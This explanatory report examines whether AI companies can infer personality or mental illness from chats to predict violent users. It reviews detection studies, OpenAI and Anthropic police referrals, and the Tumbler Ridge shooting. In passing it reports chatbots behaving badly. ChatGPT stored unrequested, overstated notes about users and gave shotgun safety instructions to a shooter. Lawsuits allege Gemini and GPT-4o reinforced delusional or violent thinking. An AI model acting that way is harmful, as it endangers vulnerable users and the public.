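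A suitable study would assess the personality and mental health of many consenting users, then check their accounts for confirmed misuse. It would also have to record their conduct signals, to find out whether the traits improved prediction beyond those signals. If 1 user in 1,000 commits fraud, researchers would need about 100,000 participants to observe 100 fraudsters. To observe 100 attackers in a year at the illustrative rate of 1 in 5 million, they would need 500 million participants.

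## Can a provider infer personality or mental health from conversations?

Even if researchers found a trait that predicted misuse, a company could not make 100 million users fill in a psychological questionnaire, so it would have to guess the trait from what they type. Models can do this better than chance, but their guesses about individual users are often wrong. When researchers looked for depressive symptoms in ordinary ChatGPT histories, only about a third of the people their model flagged had them. Such guesses would also predict misuse less well than the trait itself.

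### How a model turns text into a score

Researchers first ask volunteers to share their conversations and fill in a questionnaire. For depression, this is usually the PHQ-8 or PHQ-9, which ask about symptoms over the past two weeks. A score of 10 or more means at least moderate symptoms, but it is not a diagnosis. For personality, most studies use the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability.

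A model then scores each person based on their text. The simplest models count words, such as "I" or "never", and learn a weight for each type of word. Some researchers instead retrain a language model on labelled examples or ask a general-purpose one to rate the writer. They check the model's scores against questionnaire scores from people whose data was not used to train it. Medical records could also be used for this check, but the studies of chatbot users described here all rely on questionnaires.

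### Depression

The most relevant test is *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026), which used 187,093 conversations from 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada. Of these people, 195 scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire. About 5.7 per cent of those 195 people's conversations concerned mental health, compared with 3.1 per cent for everyone else, and 14.2 per cent took place between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7 per cent. They also used "I" and similar words more often.

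But the two groups overlapped heavily. The best model had an area under the curve of 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5. It found 49 per cent of the people with moderate or worse symptoms. Of the people it flagged, 34 per cent had such symptoms, compared with 25 per cent of people picked at random. Sehgal and colleagues concluded that the model was too weak for screening.

*Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from a specialised app. The researchers retrained a language model on conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by their employer, Slingshot AI, and tested it on 422 users who were not in the training data. Its estimates correlated at 0.67 with PHQ-9 scores, and the area under the curve was 0.88. It identified 92 per cent of the people who scored 10 or more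 and correctly ruled out 64 per cent of the others.

The gap between these results has at least two causes. People talk to Ash about their mood and sleep, while most ChatGPT conversations are about something else. The models also differed, since the best one in the ChatGPT study only counted words by category. A provider that ran a much stronger model over its users' histories would probably beat 0.59, but it might not reach 0.88.

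The Ash result also depends on an unusual group of users. Because 82 per cent of them scored 10 or more, 91 per cent of the model's flags were right. With the same error rates, only about 47 per cent would be right among the ChatGPT volunteers. The model was least accurate for users with minimal symptoms, who are far more common on a general chatbot. It placed only one of the 29 in the test in the correct band and rated most of the others as mildly or moderately depressed.

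Some of the error may come from the questionnaires. Tieleman and colleagues had another language model compare conversations with PHQ-9 answers, and it found a clear contradiction in about 10 per cent of cases. Some people fill in forms carelessly, so even perfect inference from the text would not match every score.

Earlier research on social media was no more encouraging. Predictions from Facebook posts or text messages correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.29 to 0.39, and a study of Instagram posts reported an area under the curve of 0.63. None of these studies tested whether a model can detect psychosis, which matters more here because schizophrenia has the strongest published link to lone attacks.

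### Will a detector work on other people?

A model can learn patterns specific to the people it was trained on and then predict less accurately for others. In one study of Facebook posts that Tieleman and colleagues cite, predictions from a model trained on white participants had a correlation of 0.39 with other white participants' depression scores, but only 0.13 with Black participants' scores.

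Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, found a related problem in chatbot conversations. They trained a classifier to tell which of seven public collections a conversation came from. Using only the users' messages, it was right 53 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent by chance. Most of the difference remained even after they matched the collections for topic, task and length.

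They then trained "user models", language models that imitate a person talking to a chatbot. These models picked up quirks of their training data. When a classifier trained only on real conversations had to pick which of two collections a user model had learned from, it was right 59 to 75 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. The model trained on paid crowdworkers' messages predicted those messages very well but did worse than every other model on the remaining six collections.

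Suh and Chang studied user models, which imitate people rather than score their traits, so their results do not show that a depression detector would fail in the same way. The results are still a good reason to test a detector on a provider's own users before trusting it, particularly if it was trained on data from users of a therapy app.

### Personality

The best evidence on personality comes from *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, an ETH Zurich study by Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026). They collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained models to sort the users into three levels of each Big Five trait. The models beat random guessing in several cases. For extraversion, accuracy was 44 per cent above the baseline on chats about relationships and personal reflection. This gain is relative, so if the baseline were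 one in three, the model would be right about 48 per cent of the time.

*AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that models predicted personality traits with at most 61 per cent accuracy, which means they put about four people in ten at the wrong level. The models did best on agreeableness and emotional stability, did poorly on conscientiousness, and were more accurate with longer chat histories.

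General-purpose models did poorly without special training. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) gave three of them transcripts of interviews about recent emotional and social experiences, then compared the models' ratings with 518 usable sets of questionnaire scores. The best correlation for any Big Five trait was 0.25, for conscientiousness, which the ETH models also had trouble with. The models gave nearly the same scores each time they read the same transcript, but those scores were mostly wrong. A company that checked only whether its classifier gave consistent scores could easily mistake that consistency for accuracy. Newer models may do better.

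A chatbot can learn more when it is instructed to draw out people's personalities. A GPT-4 chatbot with such instructions reached an average correlation of 0.44 in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), compared with 0.29 for models that only read Facebook posts in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023). But a provider that used the first method would be interviewing its users while presenting the conversation as help.

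Simple counts of chatbot activity are not a promising way to infer personality. In *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (2026), personality did not reliably predict how many messages people sent, how many questions they asked or how long they stayed. Extraverts tended to write slightly longer messages, but the difference could have been due to chance.

All of this work concerns the Big Five, but the traits most clearly linked to cheating and deepfakes are psychopathy and low Honesty-Humility. If a model could infer psychopathy as well as the GPT-4 chatbot inferred the Big Five, the Austrian correlation of 0.24 between psychopathy and intention to cheat would fall to about 0.11 (0.24 × 0.44). Of every 100 students with the highest inferred scores, about 14 would be in the top tenth for intention to cheat, compared with 19 if the company had real questionnaire scores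 and 10 if it picked students at random. Replacing 0.44 with the 0.25 from the interview study would lower the 14 to 12.

### What errors do to a weak signal

The same thing happens to a psychiatric diagnosis, whose likelihood ratio for lone attacks is only about 1.4 to begin with. If a company has to guess who has a diagnosis, and its detector does as well as the depression model did on ChatGPT histories, it will flag 49 per cent of people with a diagnosis and about 32 per cent of people without one (the second figure is calculated from the published results).

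Among 1,000 attackers, 400 have a diagnosis, and the detector flags 195 of them. It also flags 193 of the other 600, for a total of about 387 (the two counts are rounded). Among 1,000 members of the public, it flags 141 of the 290 with a diagnosis and 228 of the 710 without, for a total of 369. The likelihood ratio of a flag is 387 divided by 369, or about 1.05.

| What the company has | Attackers flagged | Public flagged | Likelihood ratio |
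|---|---|---|---|
| The true diagnosis | 40% | 29% | 1.4 |
| A detector as good as the Ash model | 58% | 52% | 1.12 |
| A detector as good as the ChatGPT model | 39% | 37% | 1.05 |

Under Bayes' rule, a ratio of 1.05 would raise the illustrative risk of an attack from 1 in 5 million to about 1 in 4.8 million. The calculation assumes that the detector has the same error rates for attackers as for everyone else. It also assumes that a diagnosis at any time in life is as easy to detect as recent depression, which is probably generous.

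Better technology cannot solve this, because a perfect detector would only get the company back to 1.4. A model might do better if it detected something else in the text, such as a threat, but that would be a conduct signal, and the diagnosis would be unnecessary.

Errors reduce the predictive value of a rare trait even more, so schizophrenia, the diagnosis with the best case for use, also needs by far the most accurate detector. With the Ash model's error rates, the likelihood ratio of 8.5 for schizophrenia would fall to about 1.1, because nearly all the flags in both groups would be false alarms. A detector that found 90 per cent of cases and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of other people would give a ratio of about 4.5.

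### How many people a distress flag would cover

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of serious distress. The company was working with more than 170 mental health experts to improve how ChatGPT responds to these users, not to identify dangerous ones. *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT’s responses to mental health concerns* reports that about 0.07 per cent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15 per cent seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT.

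ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07 per cent was about 560,000 people and 0.15 per cent was about 1.2 million. OpenAI's estimate of 560,000 covers anyone whose messages show signs of psychosis or mania, whether or not they want help, though Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* describes them as people turning to ChatGPT for mental health help. A flag for psychosis, mania or suicidal planning would cover 1.2 to 1.8 million people a week, depending on how much the groups overlap. Over a year it would cover more, since different people are in crisis at different times.

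At the illustrative rate, 160 of the 800 million users would attack somebody within a year. Schizophrenia may be 8.5 times as common among those 160 as among other users. Even if the same were true of signs of psychosis or mania, the 560,000 people flagged for those signs would include about one attacker. The flag would also miss most people with psychotic illness. If ChatGPT's users resemble the public, about 1 per cent have schizophrenia, and at most 7 in 100 of those people could be among the 0.07 per cent of users flagged in a given week.

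Finding the relevant messages is even harder because they are so rare. OpenAI estimated that about 0.01 per cent of messages contained signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a classifier with 99 per cent sensitivity and specificity would raise about 100 false alarms for each message it correctly flagged. That many false alarms would be tolerable only if the response were as mild as suggesting a helpline.

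### Traits that ChatGPT already records

ChatGPT makes some inferences about users as a by-product of its memory. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined 179,057 conversations from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found personal health information in 21 per cent of them. ChatGPT had created more than 95 per cent of its stored notes about users without an explicit request. The notes also tended to record passing symptoms as lasting diagnostic traits. For example, someone who mentions a week of bad sleep before an exam could end up with a note about insomnia.

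InternetUA's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026), an article in Ukrainian, describes a similar study of 2,050 memory entries, about 52 per cent of which contained psychological details. In one case, a user asked for bands similar to Nirvana and ChatGPT recorded that the user loved Nirvana. OpenAI has since changed the memory system, and users can turn it off. A mistake about music hardly matters, but a risk classifier that read such entries would treat guesses as facts about the user and could not check them against the original remarks.

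Age prediction, by contrast, is deliberate. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, the model uses how long an account has existed, the times of day its owner is active, changes in usage over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI strengthened the system in October 2026, and Constantin reports that the system now keeps checking new signals and can move a user into the teen version later.

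TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults wrongly stuck in the teen version. To get out, they show an identity document or a selfie to Persona, an outside verification company. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI stops predicting users' ages once they have verified them.

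OpenAI learns about some of its model's errors when adults mistaken for teenagers correct them, although teenagers mistaken for adults have little reason to complain. A company that inferred narcissism would get no such corrections, so it could not easily learn how often it was wrong.

Even age is hard to judge from text alone. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, removed messages in which 1,057 ChatGPT users described themselves, then asked a language model to infer each person's age bracket, gender and country from the rest. The model did fairly well on country but identified none of the users aged 45 or over correctly. It also misclassified half of the women as men, partly because it associated technical questions with men. OpenAI has an easier task because it has account data and only needs to separate adults from minors. But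 a model that relies on stereotypes about age and gender may well rely on them for mental illness too, where its mistakes would be harder to notice.

### Measuring the chatbot instead of the user

Microsoft researchers Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose avoiding guesses about users' hidden states. Their paper, *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, studies psychological harm that chatbots may do to their users, such as emotional dependence. Whether a conversation harms someone depends on that person's circumstances and may become clear only over months, so the provider cannot determine it from its logs. The provider can, however, see the chatbot's replies in those logs and change how the chatbot responds.

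The Microsoft system therefore looks for eight risky behaviours in the chatbot's replies, including claiming to be conscious, encouraging the user to replace human relationships with the chatbot, and promising always to agree with the user. A simple classifier picks out suspicious replies, and a language model checks them. On replies labelled by a person, 86 per cent of the system's flags were correct on average, and it found 76 per cent of the cases. Akpinar and colleagues warn against using the flags to judge particular users.

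Their research concerns harm to users, so it does not show how to find users who want to harm others, but the same reasoning applies. A provider worried about violence can see whether a user asked for a bomb recipe and whether the chatbot supplied one, but not whether the user is a psychopath.

Observable behaviour can still be hard to interpret. The language model on its own flagged 27 per cent of replies from Replika, a companion chatbot, as claims to have a physical body. Most of those replies contained stage directions, so it may have mistaken role-play for literal claims. Users' threats can also be role-play.

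## How do AI companies now decide that a user is dangerous?

OpenAI uses software to flag worrying conversations, and its staff then decide whether to dismiss the case, ban the user or tell the police. Its published procedure deals mostly with what users write and do, and does not mention diagnoses or personality scores. But since banning a Canadian user who went on to kill eight people, OpenAI has loosened its rules for calling the police. It now also reacts to signs of distress and of fixation on violence, which are harder to classify as conduct.

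### From a flag to a police referral

In April 2026, OpenAI described how it decides that a user is dangerous. Software first scans users' writing and account activity. When it flags something, a trained reviewer examines the conversation, its surrounding context and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI says it does this because software can detect a worrying signal but miss what the user meant. If someone asks how a school shooter got into the building, earlier messages may show that the user is writing a thriller.

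The reviewer can dismiss the case, find that the user broke OpenAI's rules, or escalate it because the user may commit violence. A ban only requires proof that the user broke a rule, which the conversation itself can provide, but to escalate the case the reviewer has to judge what the user might do next. OpenAI can therefore ban someone without believing that they will hurt anybody. Most of its action over violence goes no further than the user's account, and users can appeal.

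Investigators assess the overall risk in escalated cases with structured criteria, much as threat assessors do. If they find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police. OpenAI has published this threshold, but its post does not list the criteria behind it, so outsiders cannot tell whether suicidal thoughts, for instance, raise a user's assessed risk. The post also does not specify who makes the final decision, which has since been disputed in court.

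Anthropic's milder steps look much the same, but its police referrals are harder to compare because its report on the woman in Florida is a single case, which isn't enough to establish when a company decides to refer a user to the police.

Google faces the same problem with its chatbot, Gemini. A lawsuit described in Mother Jones (2026) alleges that Gemini sent a Florida man on delusional missions, including one that took him, armed, to the area around Miami's airport. Google replied that its safeguards "generally perform well". The allegation is about Gemini's replies, so it does not show what a user would have to write before Google called the police.

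### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had been describing scenarios involving gun violence. A group of employees debated whether to tell the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's minister for AI that the company had decided the user broke its rules but had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. OpenAI banned the account and did not contact the police.

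The teenager also used a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching people who come back after a ban, but it missed her.

On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five pupils and an educator at the local secondary school, wounded 27 other people and killed herself. OpenAI discovered the second account only after her name became public, and then passed it to the police. *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) quotes a Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) spokesman confirming that OpenAI contacted the force after the shooting.

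Two weeks after the attack, O'Leary told the minister that under its current rules, OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if it found it. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in a public letter for not alerting the police (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*).

The evidence for what the conversations contained is weaker. In September 2026 Mother Jones published what it presented as extracts. *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that they show the shooter discussing mass violence with ChatGPT for months. *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (The Canadian Press, 2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources. Even if the extracts are genuine, they do not establish how much of this material OpenAI's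 reviewers had in June 2025.

### What OpenAI admits and what it disputes

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April, and 30 more people who were at the school, including pupils and teachers, sued on 2 September. These cases made up most of the roughly 50 lawsuits that OpenAI faced over harm to users and others by early September, according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). British Columbia's government sued on 21 September. It wants OpenAI to pay the public costs of the disaster and a court to order changes in how the company handles violent conversations.

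OpenAI admits that it banned the account without telling the police and that it missed the second account. The main dispute is over the plaintiffs' allegation that OpenAI's own investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended calling the RCMP. The newer complaints add that the global affairs team, under the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators to protect the company's image. Part of this claim is made "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something that plaintiffs believe but do not know first-hand.

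Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that Lehane had any part in the original decision or that public relations plays any role in such cases. Kwon said the investigators report to him (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

The plaintiffs also argue that ChatGPT, particularly the GPT-4o model, was defective because it went along with the shooter's violent thinking and reinforced it. In the column *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, the South Korean lawyer 정 (2026) lists what nobody has proved yet, including how specific the chats were, who decided against a referral and whether a referral would have prevented the attack.

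If the plaintiffs are right, the software and the investigators both identified the risk, and a better classifier would not have helped because the same executives would have ignored its warning too. If OpenAI is right, its staff read the conversations and judged that they fell short of the threshold, so either the threshold was too high or the staff needed information that the conversations did not contain.

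### Would a psychological profile have helped?

Much other information about the shooter existed before the attack, but it was split among different organisations. The table is based mainly on Mother Jones' account.

| Signal | Kind | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios of gun violence in ChatGPT | Conduct | OpenAI |
| A second account | Conduct | OpenAI, which missed it |
| Heavy use of violent and extremist material online | Conduct | Other websites and their users |
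| A fire she started in 2023 while on hallucinogenic mushrooms | Conduct | Police, who came to the house |
| Guns in the home, which police took away and which later went back | Access to weapons | Police |
| Suicidal thoughts and involuntary time in hospital | Trait | Health services, and partly people who saw her posts online |

A profile based on her mental health would have included her suicidal thoughts and perhaps her hospital stay. These alone would have been useless for finding her. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 1.2 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and hardly any of them will attack anybody.

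The same information might have helped once the software had flagged her for gun violence. Mother Jones calls suicidality a core factor in many mass shootings, and someone who expects to die is harder to deter. But, as with schizophrenia among people who make threats, suicidality helps identify attackers only if it is less common among other flagged users, and people who type violent fantasies into a chatbot may often be suicidal too. OpenAI could begin to check its own records of banned accounts for this, although it would usually not know what those users did afterwards.

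OpenAI says the decision depended on whether she was planning something soon, and a diagnosis would not have settled that either. Evidence that she could get a gun would have been more relevant, and the police had such evidence because they had earlier taken guns from the home. Those were not the guns she used in the attack, but knowing about the seizure would have made her chats look more serious.

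The strongest argument for a referral is that it would have put the chats together with the police file. It might still have failed, as the referrals in Southport did. Mother Jones also concludes that it is hard to know whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting eight months later.

The second account was the clearest missed signal that OpenAI could have caught on its own. Returning after a ban for violent content shows that the ban did not deter the user. One threat assessor told Mother Jones that people often evade bans on various platforms and continue developing violent ideas. A Canadian law enforcement source criticized the ban itself, and thought OpenAI had tried to limit its own risk by letting the user move to another chatbot.

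### A lower bar for calling the police

Two months after the ban, OpenAI explained in *Helping people when they need it most* that it sent the conversations of users who were planning to harm others to a small team that could ban accounts. The team could refer a case to the police if it involved an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else. OpenAI did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

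O'Leary's letter describes a looser rule. OpenAI still looks for an imminent and credible risk, but it no longer requires the user to have discussed the target, means and timing. Suppose someone writes that he understands why school shooters do it, that he has started practising with his uncle's rifle and that people will soon know his name, but gives no date or victim. Reviewers could not have referred this message when they needed all three details, but they can under the new rule.

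This brings OpenAI closer to the practice of threat assessors, who also look at where someone's behaviour is heading and don't wait for a complete plan. It also gives reviewers more room to rely on their impression of the person. OpenAI has mental health and behavioural experts to help with difficult cases. An expert might recognise that a frightening message is a symptom of an illness and not a plan, but might also give too much weight to a symptom because it appears next to a threat.

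OpenAI's statement that it would now refer the Tumbler Ridge account to the police is weaker evidence for the new rule than it seems, because the company already knew the account belonged to the shooter. A fair test would take all the accounts that OpenAI banned for violence in June 2025, hide the names, and count how many the new rule would refer. The rule would look excellent if it referred five accounts, but not if it referred 5,000, because it would then have included the shooter only by referring nearly everyone.

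O'Leary wrote in a late February letter that OpenAI had brought in the experts "several months ago", so it may have changed some of its criteria before the attack. But OpenAI had reviewed the shooter's account under the old criteria, and O'Leary did not mention any second look at earlier bans. Each time a company lowers its threshold, it could recheck recently closed cases against the new one.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

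OpenAI made just over 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. At that pace it would make about 800 a year, or roughly one for every million of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025.

At the illustrative rate used earlier, 160 of those 800 million people would attack somebody in a year. Even if OpenAI referred all 160 to the police, only one referral in five would concern a future attacker. If it referred 16 of them, the share would be one in 50, and referrals would still be about 100,000 times as common among attackers as among other users. A diagnosis is 1.4 times as common among attackers as among other people. The share of justified referrals could be much higher, because the police also deal with threats and harassment. One of the two cases OpenAI cited as successes involved cyberstalking in Florida.

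These calculations show only what is possible, because OpenAI has published almost nothing about results. It says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo found no figures on which countries' police received the referrals or how many concerned threats to a particular person. There is also no published figure for an earlier quarter, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the looser rule increased referrals.

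OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports that governments made 146 requests for the content of users' conversations and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. OpenAI therefore volunteered information about possible violence more often in three months than governments asked for conversations in six months, although one request may cover several accounts.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to reporting referrals by country, bans or automatically ended chats. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that only the people who profit from these safety systems examine them.

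### The people who read the flags

Human review can correct the software's mistakes only if reviewers have time to read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that searches millions of messages and cannot keep up. OpenAI itself referred to a "small team" in August 2025.

The backlog is plausible because ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion queries a day. If the software flagged one in a million, reviewers would have 2,500 cases a day. Even at ten minutes each, a short time to read a conversation in context, reviewing them would take about 50 full-time staff. If OpenAI set the software to flag ten times as many, it would need about 500.

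OpenAI promised the Canadian government that it would periodically review the thresholds at which its software flags violence. With a lower threshold, the software flags more of the dangerous users, but reviewers have less time for each case unless the company hires more people.

Some conversations never reach the reviewers. More than nine million people use ChatGPT through business plans. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor these accounts for safety, but an AI industry source told Mother Jones that they are often a total blind spot. A threat assessor who had handled about half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots said most concerned possible violence at work.

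### What safety summaries do

A reviewer usually sees a case after the conversation, but ChatGPT can respond during it. The safety summaries that OpenAI announced in May 2026 are meant to improve that response by carrying a warning from one chat to the next.

The shooting at Florida State University shows why a user's earlier messages might matter. According to a local television station's analysis of the chat logs, cited by Mother Jones, the accused student had written about suicidal thoughts, asked what happens to school shooters in court, and asked when the student union was busiest. About three minutes before the shooting began, he asked how to take the safety off a shotgun, and ChatGPT gave him instructions. Many new gun owners need the same information, so ChatGPT could have distinguished his request from theirs only by taking his earlier messages into account.

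OpenAI tested the summaries in invented conversations written to resemble high-risk cases, and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe reply.

| Test | Harm to others | Suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 16% better | 50% better |
| Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 52% better | 39% better |

OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so a 16 per cent improvement could mean a rise from 50 to 58 per cent of replies or from 80 to 93. But if safe replies became 52 per cent more frequent, they made up at most 66 per cent beforehand, because a share can't exceed 100 per cent. So when the warning signs of violence were in an earlier chat, ChatGPT had been giving the wrong reply in at least a third of these deliberately difficult tests.

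OpenAI also graded the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations, and they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 5, an average of 4.34 could mean that most summaries contained a small error, or that about one in six was badly wrong and the rest were perfect. A bad error could be serious. If a summary records that a user "described planning a shooting" but leaves out that it was for a screenplay, the user's later questions about guns will look sinister.

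Users in OpenAI's tests of ordinary conversations had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries don't noticeably worsen replies about everyday topics such as recipes and homework. The tests don't show whether they worsen replies for crime writers, hunters or people who have recovered from a suicidal period. These users are the most likely to have a misleading summary, and a test on ordinary conversations would include few of them.

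### Are fixation and distress conduct or traits?

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. Constantin reports that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. ChatGPT will also stop reconstructing past mass attacks in detail for anyone, whatever their reason. Unlike the rule on ending chats, this one requires no judgement about the user.

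Part of what threat assessors call fixation is visible in a chat log. A company can count how often a user returns to a subject, and see whether the questions become more practical or continue after refusals. In Finland, a boy who stabbed three girls at his school had sent ChatGPT hundreds of queries over nearly four months about stabbing techniques, hiding evidence and mass killings. A company can see this conduct, but it cannot see the other part of fixation, which is whether the preoccupation has begun to crowd out friends, school or work.

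When software judges fixation by how obsessive someone sounds, it is using a trait signal. Obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example, can cause unwanted thoughts of hurting other people, often loved ones. Someone with these thoughts may ask a chatbot for reassurance dozens of times, and by a simple count of messages would look as fixated as the boy in Finland. But they want to know how to be sure they'll never hurt anyone, while an attacker wants to know how to do it. Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI as still working on how to "recognize warning signs reliably", so it's not clear whether its system will respond to how obsessive someone sounds or to what they ask.

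Distress counts here as a trait signal, even though it may pass within a week, because it describes how a person feels, not what they have done to anyone. OpenAI began looking for it in order to help. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that while some users were slipping into delusions, the company's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress.

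Even open distress remains difficult to detect. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen teenage accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. The system may have failed to detect the distress, or the rules for sending alerts may have been at fault. Either way, a company that used distress to look for attackers would be relying on a signal that its own products do not yet handle well.

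ChatGPT's replies should take a user's distress into account. If a suicidal user asks how to load a gun, a cautious answer may save that user's life, and the caution is justified even if nobody thinks the user is a danger to others. This does not justify using distress to choose accounts for review, and OpenAI does not mention using its safety summaries for that purpose.

A reviewer can test whether a flag for violence depends on conduct by deleting everything the user wrote about their own feelings and checking whether the rest still justifies a review. In the Florida State logs, the questions about school shooters' sentences, the busiest hour at the student union and the shotgun would all remain. For most of the 1.2 million people a week who show signs of suicidal planning, the same deletion would leave no evidence of a threat to others.

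## What do false alarms cost, and what does the law allow?

Between August and November 2026, Anthropic reported at least three Claude users to law enforcement after they typed explicit threats. Two later said they had been joking. The cases make the harm from a false alarm easier to see, but even afterwards it is hard to tell whether an alarm was false.

### Three threats typed into Claude

On a Friday afternoon in August, a San Francisco man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) relays a San Francisco Standard report that Anthropic banned the account and told the police the following Tuesday that the man intended to kill its employees. The man told the newspaper that he had been joking. By 4 September police had not arrested him and he faced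 no charge. The investigative reporter Boguslaw, citing the same newspaper, adds that Anthropic would not show officers the messages because of an internal policy. The police therefore had to judge the threat without seeing its exact words or what came before them.

The Florida woman wrote on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day that she had a new gun, according to the arrest report described in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic's software flagged the messages, a human team read them, and the company reported her. Deputies detained her at home without incident, and by 30 September she faced a felony charge. She later said she used AI like a "diary".

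TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026) explains that the statute behind the charge covers written threats only if another person may view them. The woman's lawyer could argue that a diary entry typed to a machine has no audience. Prosecutors could answer that Anthropic's staff did read it, and that the company's privacy policy warned users it might share data to prevent serious harm. If a court accepts that answer, a company's decision to have people read flagged chats could help make private writing a crime.

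In the third case, a South Korean man in his forties threatened on 24 November to blow up Anthropic's headquarters and to send explosives by courier. According to 环球时报's *韩国男子与Claude聊天扬言炸Anthropic公司，惊动FBI* (2026), Anthropic told the FBI, which told the South Korean police, and they traced him through his IP address. Officers went to his home on 2 December while a special unit stood by. He said Claude's answers had annoyed him and that he had been joking. New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reports that police found nothing dangerous and closed the case.

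The South Korean case looks most like a false alarm, although the absence of explosives in the man's flat shows only that he had none there that day. The San Francisco man's explanation may be true, but he would also have had reason to give it if he had meant the threat. The charge against the Florida woman does not establish that she is guilty.

The delays are also hard to interpret. Four days passed between the San Francisco messages and the police report, and eight between the South Korean chat and the visit. Either Anthropic was slow to act on what it thought was an imminent attack, or its threshold for calling the police is lower than imminent danger. Brinsa points out that Anthropic's policies say what the company may do but not who decides, how quickly or at what threshold.

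Anthropic was also the intended victim in two of the three cases, which gives it a stake in the decision and perhaps better information. Its security staff track worrying people through what the company calls a "person-of-interest process", and according to Boguslaw they were already tracking several people whom the company later reported. Boguslaw objects that this amounts to "pre-crime" policing and that the company uses the same system to watch peaceful protesters. But the danger to staff is real. Brinsa writes that days after the August messages, guards stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby who said an executive would be killed.

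All three alarms responded to conduct as plain as a chat log can show, but at least one probably flagged someone who was only angry.

### From a lost account to a police visit

A user who is wrongly banned loses the tool and whatever they kept in it, which could be months of work or, for the woman in Florida, a diary. Users can usually appeal. The ban does more harm if the user was in distress, because they may have been relying on the tool.

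A police visit can't be undone in the same way. The Florida woman will have an arrest on record even if a court clears her, and the Brazilian farmer whom OpenAI reported spent 54 days in custody. Officers who arrive expecting a gunman may also frighten or misread a person in crisis. In about a fifth of the fatal US police shootings that The Washington Post counted over the decade from 2015, the person killed had shown signs of mental illness. Nearly all police encounters with people in crisis end without a death, so the risk from a single visit is small. But a visit is most dangerous for the people a trait-based classifier would pick out.

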